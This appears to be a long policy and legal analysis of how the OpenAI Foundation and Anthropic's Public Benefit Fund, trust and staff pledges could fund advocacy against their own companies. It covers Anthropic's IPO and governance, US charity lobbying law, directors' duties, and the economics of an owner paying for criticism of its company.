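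The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees cannot make that decision. Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

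### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

In 2023, investors seemed to be the main threat to the trust. Since then, Anthropic has given Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, Class N shares that carry no general vote. The people who could now overrule the trust are inside the company.

In the joint override that Mowshowitz describes, the founders would vote through their Class F share and the employees presumably through Class E. Popular AI says Class E carries votes on specified protections. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic distributes Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged nothing would therefore have little or no say. How hard an override would be depends mainly on how large a majority of those votes it requires.

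OpenAI's history suggests that employees might well side with the executives. After its board fired Altman, most of the staff demanded his return, though they had no formal vote, and he was back within days. They held valuable equity, and the dispute threatened its price. If Anthropic's trust elected directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could put the same pressure on the trustees and might also be able to vote them down.

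An employee who has promised half her stock to malaria charities has an unselfish reason to want a high share price. She may also care a great deal about AI safety and support a trust that is trying to slow the company down. The rule for Class E votes favours people with charitable plans, but we can't tell from the rule whether they would side with the trust.

The founders' advantage will end once fewer than three of them have been in Founder LLC for 90 days. The Class F and Class E shares will then disappear, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also divide at that point into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the company quickly.

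### The trustees

The trust has four members and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

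Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still on the trust. The others included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the trustee best known for technical work on AI safety. None of the current four became known for such work. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees may be good at noticing a conflict of interest or a badly run audit, but they would probably have to rely on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to tell them whether a model was too dangerous to release.

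Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the OpenAI company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to fill the second Foundation-only seat that the attorneys general required.

Frazier described the trust as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thought could either protect Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees have since elected their own successors, so the founders' influence may have faded. But the trustees have never publicly opposed the company, so their independence is hard to judge.

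### The public offering

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus. It set the offer price at $83 a share on 18 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the offering was the largest in history.

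Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which the company was to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting employees' options and restricted shares, and about $2 trillion at the opening price.

The restrictions on selling Anthropic stock matter more than these records to anyone hoping to fund grants with it. According to The Tech Portal, most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so the earliest large donations from Anthropic stock are likely to come from them.

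### The size of the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its prospectus. The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add up to another 2% whenever the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline at the time.

The fund's size depends on the valuation used. Five per cent of $965 billion is about $48 billion. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic allotted the fund 846.8 million Class N shares in the prospectus, worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $94 billion when trading opened. At the offer price, the fund starts with roughly half as much equity as the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. Unlike the Foundation's shares, Anthropic's now have a public market price.

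The additional shares could be just as important. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and Anthropic's value reached $2.25 trillion, the board could give the fund another 2%, worth $45 billion, but it wouldn't have to. A board that disliked the fund's grants could withhold the extra shares without cancelling any grant or explaining its decision.

The fund would have to sell stock to make grants in cash. Dividends are unlikely to supply much soon, since Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, most of them for computing. Class N shares convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the fund should have no trouble finding buyers. But the longest waiting period for selling has a threshold of 0.5%, and the fund holds about ten times that. The fund may be unable to sell before November 2027 if that rule covers it.

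### A company-owned fund

Anthropic's wholly owned fund is a limited liability company (LLC), not a charity. A charity must keep its assets in charitable use, and a state attorney general can sue to enforce this. An LLC has no such duty unless its owner writes one into the governing agreement. Anthropic said in October that it would describe the fund's governance in the coming months.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that Anthropic argued for a new fund because it would have more flexibility and scale. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example was AI's effect on jobs. The company had already committed $200 million to study AI's economic effects but thought that "bolder approaches may be needed".

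Research on job losses could embarrass Anthropic, as could grants to workers Claude has replaced. A fund with $70 billion could pay for a great deal of both. If it gave away 1% of its holding a year, that would be $700 million, about 17 times what the OpenAI Foundation granted in 2025.

However, Anthropic's ownership of the fund makes hostile grants much less likely. Until the fund sells or donates its shares, they belong indirectly to Anthropic's other shareholders. The fund's managers will presumably answer to the company, which can replace them unless the governing agreement prevents it. If they paid for a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company would be financing both sides of the case. Anthropic's directors may spend money on the public's behalf because the company is a public benefit corporation, but they seem unlikely to approve such a grant.

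Anthropic could reduce this problem in two ways. It could put the fund under managers it cannot dismiss, or it could have the fund make large, irrevocable gifts of stock to independent foundations. If the fund gave a new foundation 100 million shares, worth $8.3 billion at the offer price, Anthropic would have no say in how the foundation spent the money. The foundation could also sell the shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, so that criticizing Anthropic no longer threatened its income. Anthropic's remark about large donations to nonprofits is consistent with such a gift, but the company has not promised one.

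### The bar on lobbying

Anthropic has barred the fund's equity from being spent on lobbying or political contributions, both in the United States and abroad, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. The bar protects the public from abuse, since a company with a $70 billion political budget could overwhelm almost any opponent.

It also stops the fund from paying anyone to lobby for a law governing the industry's general pace, which may be the most useful kind of advocacy. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development alone, because it thinks restraint has to cover the whole industry. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. If Mowshowitz is right and Amodei keeps his promise, Anthropic will delay its own models when they seem unsafe but leave the industry's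 general pace to laws and agreements.

The bar on funding lobbying applies only to the money Anthropic has set aside for the public. The company can still lobby, and its own donations to policy groups do not come from the fund's equity. If a bill required tests that cost Anthropic $2 billion a year, the company could spend its ordinary revenue opposing the bill, but the fund could not pay a consumer group to lobby for it.

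It is unclear exactly what the bar covers. A university could presumably use a grant to publish evidence that tests save lives, and a senator could then cite it. It is less clear whether a charity could sell donated shares, mix the proceeds with its other income and hire a lobbyist. Anthropic's announcement is compatible with a strict rule that requires every recipient to promise not to lobby with the money, and with a loose one that covers only the fund's own spending.

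### What the founders and employees have pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is mostly Anthropic stock. At the end of September, they together reported holding about 1.7 billion Class A shares, some as options. At $83 a share, those were worth about $141 billion, so the pledge covers about $113 billion of that, much more than the Public Benefit Fund.

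About half the employees pledge equity to charity through a separate programme, and Anthropic matches it. The company has not put a dollar value on these pledges, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, including the fund's 5%. If the 20% also includes the founders' pledge of about 8%, that leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares, or very roughly $100 billion at the offer price. Since the 20% is rounded, the true figure could easily be $15 billion higher or lower.

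Anthropic owns the fund, but its founders and employees choose who receives the money they have pledged. One engineer may support animal welfare, and another may support a group that wants to ban the product she works on. A critic turned down by one of these thousands of donors can ask another, whereas the fund's refusal would be final.

Smaller donors also have less to lose from successful criticism. If a campaign reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the fund would lose about $700 million, a typical founder about $200 million, and an employee with $10 million in stock $100,000. Olson's problem favours the critics here, because each small shareholder bears so little of the company's loss that she can ignore it. She could also avoid the loss entirely by selling her shares before donating.

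An employee who finances a lawsuit against her employer may still find it harder to get promoted, and a founder who did so would be an executive of the company he was attacking. People who have left Anthropic with their stock face less of this pressure. Donors might also not give what they pledged, and none of the published terms gives outsiders a way to enforce a pledge. Any stock that donors give to a charity is subject to the legal limits on charities' lobbying.

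### Where a critic could look for money

The trust has no money for grants, but it could help critics indirectly because it elects directors to the board that decides how the fund will operate and whether it receives more shares. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to pay for independent scrutiny, they could elect directors who would give the fund's managers secure terms and a budget for outside research. Together the trust and the fund could then do much of what the OpenAI Foundation could do alone, but several directors would have to agree, and the founders and employees might be able to stop it.

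The fund is best suited to large, uncontroversial projects, such as payments to workers who lose their jobs or studies of how AI affects wages. It might also support safety research that exposes weaknesses in Claude, since the company could use the results. It is unlikely to fund anyone who wants to sue Anthropic or lobby for rules that the company opposes.

A critic's best chance of funding is with individual employees and former employees, who can decide quickly and do not need a colleague's approval. Walker's survey supports this, since he found individual patrons less cautious than foundations. But individuals can stop giving as easily as they start. An engineer with $10 million also probably could not support an organisation for decades, as a founder's foundation with $16 billion could.

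## What US charity and tax law allows

US law lets a charity pay for most kinds of advocacy against a company it owns. It can fund critical research, lawsuits and public education with no fixed limit. It must stay out of elections. A large charity can spend very little of its budget on lobbying, but it can support other charities that lobby.

These rules apply to the OpenAI Foundation and to any charity that receives stock from Anthropic's founders and employees. They do not apply to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because it is a company-owned LLC. The fund's bar on lobbying is Anthropic's own rule.

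### Elections and lobbying

The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from income tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000), a guide by the law firm Venable, describes an "absolute prohibition" on such organisations intervening for or against a candidate for public office. If a senator blocked a bill on chatbot safety, the Foundation could not pay for advertisements urging voters to remove him.

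A charity may lobby, and it can choose between two tests for how much is allowed. Under the default test, lobbying must be no "substantial part" of its activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never said how much is substantial. According to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax practitioners advise that 3% to 5% of a charity's overall activities is safe, counting volunteers' work and social media posts as well as money.

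A charity that lobbies too much under this test can lose its tax exemption. The IRS may also charge it 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year, and charge another 5% to managers who agreed to the spending knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

Congress was concerned about this test and added an alternative in 1976, according to a Treasury explanation reproduced by Tax Notes. Under section 501(h), a charity can elect to have the IRS judge its lobbying only by how much it spends on it, measured against a fixed scale.

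### The $1 million cap

The scale allows a charity to spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity's limit reaches that cap when it spends $17 million a year, because the first $1.5 million allows $225,000 of lobbying and the remaining $15.5 million allows $775,000.

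A charity can spend no more than a quarter of the allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. The rest is for direct lobbying, in which the charity contacts legislators itself.

| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
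| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% | $250,000 |

The last row is close to the OpenAI Foundation's position, because the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months of 2026. At that level of spending, it could spend at most 0.1% of its budget on lobbying, while OpenAI, the company, has no such cap.

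The Foundation appears to have made the election, because OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 includes a completed section for charities that have done so. The nonprofit spent $7.8 million that year, which gave it a lobbying limit of $538,765, and it reported no lobbying spending.

A charity that exceeds the cap must pay a tax of 25% of the excess, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), but it loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150% of the total allowed. A very large charity could therefore keep its exemption while spending $1.5 million a year on lobbying and paying $125,000 a year in tax, which is still trivial beside a billion-dollar budget.

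The Foundation might be able to spend more on lobbying if it revoked the election and returned to the default test. Practitioners advise that a charity can safely devote 3% to 5% of its activities to lobbying, which would be $30 million to $50 million for one that spends $1 billion a year. But the IRS or a court might not accept that share for a charity this large, so the Foundation would be risking its tax exemption. Without the exemption, it would owe 21% federal tax on its gains from selling OpenAI shares, or $2.1 billion on every $10 billion of gain. A cautious board would probably keep the election and find other ways to spend its money.

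### Advocacy outside the cap

The U.S. Code counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, and courts and regulators do not make legislation in this sense. The Foundation could also, for example, pay lawyers for families suing OpenAI, file a complaint about ChatGPT with the Federal Trade Commission, or hire experts to comment on a federal agency's proposed rule, and none of it would count towards the $1 million.

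Public education is also outside the cap if the charity is careful about what it asks people to do. For a charity that has made the election, a message to the public generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. An advertisement warning parents about long hours with chatbots is education, but it becomes lobbying if it adds "tell your senator to vote for the age-check bill". A stricter rule applies to mass-media advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, when an advertisement may count as lobbying even if it doesn't ask anyone to contact a legislator.

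Under the exemption for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", a report may even endorse a bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not directly urge them to contact legislators. A university institute could use a Foundation grant to publish a study concluding that Congress should require safety tests, and send it to every member of Congress. Separately, the institute's staff could advise a congressional committee that asked in writing for their help.

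Ballot measures are the main hidden risk. The law treats voters as legislators when they decide a ballot measure, so asking them to support an initiative on AI is direct lobbying. A single statewide campaign can cost many times the Foundation's yearly lobbying allowance.

The cap therefore applies to only one of the five forms of adverse advocacy set out at the start, lobbying for industry-wide rules, and to public campaigns that turn into such lobbying. A foundation with a $1 billion budget could legally spend $900 million on critical research, $99 million on litigation and $1 million on lobbying, so the limits on lobbying cannot be the reason if it funds no critics.

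### Grants to charities that lobby

A charity can also give money to other charities that lobby. A general support grant does not count toward the donor's lobbying limit if none of it is earmarked for lobbying. The recipient can lobby within its own limit.

This can greatly increase the lobbying that a foundation supports. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gave $5 million each to 200 independent charities that had no other income. Each could spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, for a total of $80 million, while the Foundation itself spent nothing on lobbying. Splitting the same money among more, smaller charities would raise the total, because they may spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying.

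Two conditions apply. The Foundation cannot agree with a recipient, in writing or otherwise, that the money will pay for lobbying. It also cannot divide itself into 200 charities and claim 200 allowances, because when one charity controls others through board seats or their governing documents, all of them that have made the election share a single limit. A foundation can therefore multiply its allowance only by giving up control over how recipients use the money.

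General support grants suit critics unusually well because they allow the most lobbying and give the funder the least say in the critics' work. A group with such a grant could lobby for a bill that OpenAI opposed, even if the OpenAI Foundation's directors disliked it. The directors could not demand the money back for that reason, but they could decline to renew the grant.

### What a separate 501(c)(4) could add

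Some advocacy groups run a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), which covers what the tax code calls social welfare organisations. These may lobby without limit and may do some election work as long as it is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). For example, a 501(c)(4) could spend $50 million a year lobbying for AI safety tests and also spend some money helping candidates who supported the tests.

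The OpenAI Foundation could not simply pass its own money through a noncharity that lobbies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has a separate rule for "transfers to noncharities that lobby", which counts an unrestricted grant as the donor's own lobbying to the extent that the recipient lobbies. The Foundation could restrict its grant to research or education, but the recipient would then need other money to pay for lobbyists.

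Anthropic's current and former employees are a more promising source of lobbying money. They could give stock directly to a 501(c)(4), but they would lose the income tax deduction for gifts to charity, which could save a well-paid engineer about $350,000 in federal tax on a $1 million gift. They would probably also have to use stock they had not already pledged, because Anthropic's programme is for gifts to charity.

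One useful arrangement would be for the Foundation to pay a charity to measure how chatbots affect teenagers, and for a 501(c)(4) funded by individual donors to pay lobbyists to take the findings to Congress.

### Why the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under US tax law, not a private foundation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its founders had believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue their mission. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, concludes that the recapitalization did not change the nonprofit's status, though some commentators thought it had.

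Under the usual test, a charity qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years came from the public, which here includes governments and other publicly supported charities. On its 2024 return, the nonprofit counted $7.7 million of public support from 2020 to 2024, out of total support of $8.9 million, or about 87%. Almost all the rest was interest and other investment income.

Those amounts are tiny compared with what the organisation now holds, but the form excludes any gain from selling capital assets. Exchanging its old interest in OpenAI for shares therefore did not necessarily change the percentage, and selling $10 billion of shares probably would not either.

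Interest and dividends do count toward total support. If public support stayed at $7.7 million over five years, about $15.4 million of investment income would reduce the public share to a third. A foundation that kept $400 million in cash at 4% interest would earn $16 million in a year. It might still qualify as a public charity under a more lenient test, which requires 10% public support and some evidence that the charity serves and answers to the public, or under a different category.

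A large gift from the company would be a bigger problem, because the test counts a single donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of the total. If OpenAI gave the Foundation $500 million in cash, public support would fall from 87% to about 3.5% of the total, based on the 2024 figures. This gives the Foundation a tax reason to raise cash by selling shares to outsiders.

### What private foundation status would change

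Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company, and Congress regulates them more closely than public charities. Three of the rules would matter to the OpenAI Foundation. The first requires private foundations to distribute 5% of their assets a year, and those that distribute too little must pay an excise tax under section 4942 (EY, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation is not subject to this requirement, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. It held $140 billion in equity at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is $7 billion, about 170 times what it granted that year.

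The lobbying rule would change little. A private foundation cannot make the 501(h) election, and it must pay a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, with a much larger tax if it does not correct the breach. These taxes effectively ban lobbying, but the foundation can still fund litigation, nonpartisan research and the general support of charities that lobby. A funder with a billion-dollar budget would directly lose the right to spend $1 million on lobbying.

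The limit on business holdings would end the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI. Congress created the limit in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while charities received little from the shares. A private foundation may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the share its insiders hold, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of IRS guidance. The limit is 35% if an unrelated outsider effectively controls the company, and a foundation may always hold up to 2%.

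The Foundation's 26% of the equity would exceed the ordinary limit, but its Class N shares would be a much harder problem. Treasury regulations measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and those shares carry the sole power to appoint OpenAI's board, so the Foundation would probably count as holding all or nearly all the voting stock even if it sold most of its ordinary shares.

A private foundation usually has five years to sell a holding that it received as a gift, and the IRS can extend that period. It gave more time to a foundation that had inherited stock in a company with a large and complex hotel business, according to CSUSB's *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025). The limit on business holdings also does not cover investments held mainly to carry out a foundation's charitable mission. The OpenAI Foundation might argue that its shares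 qualify, though that may be harder to show for a stake in one of the most valuable companies in the world.

In 2018 Congress added an exception for companies that a foundation owns outright. Congress designed it for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The foundation must own all the voting stock and must not have bought it, and the company must pass all its net operating income to the foundation soon after the end of each year. The company must also operate independently, including by having a majority of foundation directors who are not directors or officers of the company.

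OpenAI does not fit this exception. It has many other shareholders and no profits to pass on, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Congress lets a private foundation keep an entire company only if the two have largely separate leadership. The OpenAI Foundation does not have to meet this requirement because it is a public charity.

Private foundation status would therefore make the OpenAI Foundation much more like the Ford Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation would have less to lose by funding OpenAI's critics, but it would give up its powers to appoint directors and halt a release. Whether the public would benefit depends on how much the present board uses those powers.

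### Whether funding a critic is imprudent

Tax law permits these grants, but the Foundation's directors also have duties under state law. One objection is that a director who pays someone to damage the charity's main asset is being careless with its money. Suppose the Foundation owns 25% of a company worth $1.25 trillion and gives $10 million to a campaign that has a 1% chance of reducing the company's value by 1%. That reduction would cost the Foundation about $3.1 billion, so the expected loss is about $31 million. Including the $10 million given, the grant's total expected cost is about $41 million, and a careful director should ask whether it would do more good than spending $41 million on medical research.

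The charity should take that into account, but it can't justify refusing every such grant. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain that directors' duties "run to the nonprofit entity in light of its charitable purposes". The shares are valuable to the charity because it can use them to carry out those purposes. If spending $41 million on the campaign would do more to make AI benefit humanity than spending it on anything else, loyalty to the charity is a reason to make the grant.

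Aprill and her colleagues apply this reasoning to the decision to remove Altman. One earlier conflict seems to have been over a report in which Helen Toner, then a director, expressed concern about the pace of AI development and described how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to hurry. If that account was right, Aprill and her colleagues think the directors who fired Altman were acting responsibly, even though the dispute threatened the value of a company worth $80 billion or more. Funding outside critics is less drastic than dismissing the chief executive.

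The prudence argument also counts against keeping so much of a foundation's wealth in one company. Delaware and California have both adopted a uniform law that requires charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances mean that their purposes are better served without diversification. A foundation with nearly all its wealth in one company has not diversified. Directors worried about the endowment would first sell some shares. If they keep the shares because control of OpenAI serves the mission, they have already put the mission ahead of financial safety and cannot easily refuse a grant on the ground that it does the same.

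A director who opposed the grant might have a stronger argument based on the charity's purpose. The certificate of incorporation that Aprill and her colleagues quoted gave that purpose as providing for "research, development and distribution" of AI technology that would benefit the public. Lobbying for limits on that technology fits this wording awkwardly, though it fits OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity much better.

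Courts would usually accept either decision if the directors informed themselves and had no significant personal interest in the result. The second condition is a difficulty for the Foundation because its eight outside directors each received between about $53,000 and $144,000 from related organisations in 2024, and nothing from the charity itself. The return nevertheless classes all eight as independent. Under the Delaware case law that Aprill and her colleagues cite, whether a director's interest is large enough to affect a decision depends on the facts. A refusal by directors with a stake in OpenAI may therefore be easier to challenge than a grant approved by directors with none.

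A charity can lose its tax exemption if it provides too much private benefit, so grants that help the company carry more legal risk than grants that oppose it. For example, a programme that paid schools to buy ChatGPT could be riskier than a grant to parents campaigning against it.

### Who can enforce these duties

Critics cannot sue for a grant they were refused, and members of the public usually cannot sue a charity's directors. State attorneys general are the main enforcers. Delaware's attorney general can act to keep the charity's assets in charitable use and make its directors perform their duties. California's may be able to protect assets there, but the board's composition and other internal matters fall to Delaware, which Aprill and her colleagues call "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits.

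Both offices used this authority to obtain the conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization. Not For Private Gain had argued to them in May 2025 that OpenAI's mission was enforceable because of their power over the nonprofit board's decisions. That power is better suited to preventing abuse than to improving a charity's choice of grants. An attorney general could challenge a sale of shares to insiders for less than they are worth, or a grant that served only the company, but would have little basis for suing directors who chose to fund cancer research over a campaign for safety tests.

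An attorney general might even take the company's side. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the charity that controls the Hershey chocolate company from selling it. If the Foundation funded a campaign that threatened thousands of jobs in California, the state's elected attorney general could come under similar pressure.

Delaware allows only a charity's members to sue on its behalf, and in many Delaware charities the directors are the only members. OpenAI's nonprofit reported in its 2024 return that it has members who can elect its board, but that answer doesn't identify them. If they are the directors, a director who loses a vote and leaves the board may also lose the right to sue. A Delaware court could authorise someone else to sue, but Aprill and her colleagues describe that as rare.

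The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but it mostly checks whether the charity is pursuing some valid exempt purpose, and generally not whether it is following the exact purpose in its certificate of incorporation. It is therefore unlikely to examine whether OpenAI's mission requires the Foundation to pay critics.

OpenAI's other shareholders would have the strongest financial reason to object to grants that fund advocacy against the company. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery held, in a case about the retailer Sears Hometown, that a controlling shareholder must not use its votes to harm the company or the other shareholders, either knowingly or through gross negligence. That rule may not cover a grant the Foundation makes from its own money, because the Foundation would not be using its votes. Shareholders would have a better case against a director who sat on the boards of both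 the Foundation and the company and gave the company's confidential information to a campaigner.

If OpenAI listed on the stock market, it would have many more shareholders who might sue over the Foundation's grants to the company's critics. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claims that OpenAI would be the first 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public, and warns investors of "a growing mountain of unresolved legal questions". The Foundation could reduce the risk of a lawsuit by letting directors who do not serve the company decide on these grants, and by recording why each one serves the mission.

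## Economic theory and statistical studies

The law allows the OpenAI Foundation to fund most kinds of advocacy against OpenAI, so its financial interest in the company may be the bigger obstacle. By simple arithmetic, critical research would cost the Foundation little, while a law that slowed the whole industry could cost it tens of billions of dollars. Studies of Danish companies suggest that foundation directors look after a company's profits even when they have no personal financial stake. Studies of American corporate foundations suggest that some of their giving serves the company.

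### What a 1% fall would cost

If a campaign lowers a company's value by some percentage, a foundation's shares in the company lose the same percentage. The OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion in equity at the end of 2025, so a 1% fall would cost it $1.4 billion, about 34 times what it gave away that year. Its warrant would also lose value, probably more than 1%, because the warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

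The Foundation gave so little in 2025 that comparing the loss with that year's giving makes it look worse than it is. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called that year's round OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date. In 2026 the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, and at that rate the $1.4 billion loss is a little under a year's giving. If the Foundation eventually gave away everything it owned, a 1% fall in its assets would reduce its total giving by 1%.

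A campaign may also fail, in which case the foundation loses only the grant. Suppose a grant of g has a probability p of success, and success would prevent harm worth B to the public. A funder with no stake in the company should make the grant if pB is greater than g. An owner should make it if p(B − dE) is greater than g. (Both rules assume that a dollar spent on the funder's other grants does a dollar's worth of good.)

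If spending $10 million on advocacy gives a 10% chance of preventing a harm, a funder with no stake in OpenAI should pay as long as preventing it is worth more than $100 million. If success would also take 1% off OpenAI's value, the OpenAI Foundation should pay only if preventing the harm is worth more than $1.5 billion, because its shares would lose value. But $1.5 billion is only $15 each for 100 million people, and many harms from a product used by hundreds of millions could exceed that.

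### A charity's purpose and its unsold shares

An ordinary shareholder has no financial reason to care about B, but for the Foundation's directors B is the goal. The safety rule from the start of this report would save the public $1 billion and cost one company $500 million. An owner with 26% of that company would lose $130 million. The Foundation should support the rule unless its other grants do more than about $7.70 of good for every dollar spent.

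A foundation that owns only part of the company is more willing to support a rule that hurts it than a sole owner would be. If the rule saved the public only $200 million, the company would lose more than everyone else gained. But the Foundation's share of the loss would be $130 million, so a director who ignored the other shareholders would count the rule as a gain for humanity. The temptation grows as the Foundation sells shares, because it bears less of the loss but keeps the power to appoint the board.

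The loss also matters less if the Foundation never sells most of its shares. With a 1% lower share price at the end of 2025, its $25 billion commitment would have required 18.0% of its equity instead of 17.8%. If the directors mean to keep the rest permanently and the company pays no dividends, a slightly lower share price hardly affects what they can do.

OpenAI describes the shares differently. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will use it to fund philanthropy. On its structure page, OpenAI describes the Foundation as positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI’s success". Directors who think like this will count the whole $1.4 billion as money taken from future grants.

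### Rules that bind rivals too

How much a rule costs OpenAI depends on which other companies have to follow it. Suppose compulsory safety tests would cost OpenAI $1 billion a year. If it alone had to run them, it couldn't raise its prices without losing customers to cheaper rivals, and slower releases might cost it another $200 million in profit. The Foundation's 26% share of the $1.2 billion total would be $312 million a year.

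If every developer had to run the same tests, they could all raise their prices. OpenAI's customers might then pay $700 million of the cost, and some small rivals might leave the market, with their customers moving to OpenAI and adding $100 million a year to its profit. OpenAI would then lose $200 million. The Foundation's share of that loss would be $52 million, a sixth of what the Foundation would lose if the rule applied only to OpenAI.

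A $50 million test costs a company with $50 billion in sales 0.1% of its revenue, but it costs a company with $100 million in sales half its revenue. OpenAI could even gain overall if the tests drove out enough small rivals.

Some rules are expensive for an owner even though they treat every company alike. OpenAI is using up cash, so its value depends on profits it expects to make later. Suppose a law made every developer wait two years before building more powerful models, and this delayed all of OpenAI's future income and spending by the same period. At a discount rate of 10%, the company's present value would fall by about 17%. The Foundation would lose about $24 billion, nearly as much as it has committed to health and AI resilience. The true loss might be smaller, since companies that were no longer racing could spend less on computing.

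A director who feared a catastrophe might still think this a bargain. If the delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at about $30,000 each. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to save a life. A director who thought the risk was zero would see no benefit to weigh against the $24 billion cost. The two could vote differently even if they agreed on every figure about OpenAI's finances.

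### Which kinds of advocacy are cheap for an owner

The table gives the Foundation's loss or gain if each of several kinds of advocacy succeeds. The effects on OpenAI are invented, except for that of the two-year delay, which is calculated. The table counts a permanent yearly loss as ten times its annual amount, which is equivalent to using a discount rate of 10%.

| Result of the advocacy | Change in OpenAI's value | Foundation's 26% share |
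|---|---|---|
| A campaign against a rival sends customers to OpenAI | +$200 million | +$52 million |
| A study leads 100,000 people to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions for good | −$240 million | −$62 million |
| Families suing OpenAI win $1 billion in damages | −$1 billion | −$260 million |
| Every developer must run the safety tests | −$2 billion | −$520 million |
| OpenAI alone must run the safety tests | −$12 billion | −$3.1 billion |
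| Every developer must wait two years | −$94 billion | −$24 billion |

How hostile the advocacy looks has little to do with what it costs the Foundation. A lawsuit against OpenAI costs the Foundation half as much as a modest testing rule that doesn't name the company, because OpenAI pays the damages once but pays for the tests every year. This comparison would not hold if the judgment encouraged thousands of similar claims.

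An owner that followed this arithmetic would fund research fairly readily, because much research finds nothing that hurts the company, and a damaging result usually costs it less than a lasting change in the law. The owner would most want to study harms that are worse at rival companies. If OpenAI's chatbot already had strict age checks, for instance, research on children using chatbots without them might win OpenAI customers. Such a grant is therefore weak evidence that a foundation is independent of its company, while a grant to a group that wants to slow the whole industry would be much stronger evidence.

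### Whether directors with no stake care about profits

The arithmetic matters only if directors care what the shares are worth, and standard economic theory gives a reason to doubt that they do. Shareholders usually push managers and directors to pursue profit by replacing them or paying them in stock. Many foundation directors face neither pressure. If they were indifferent to profit, they might give little thought to approving a grant that hurt the company.

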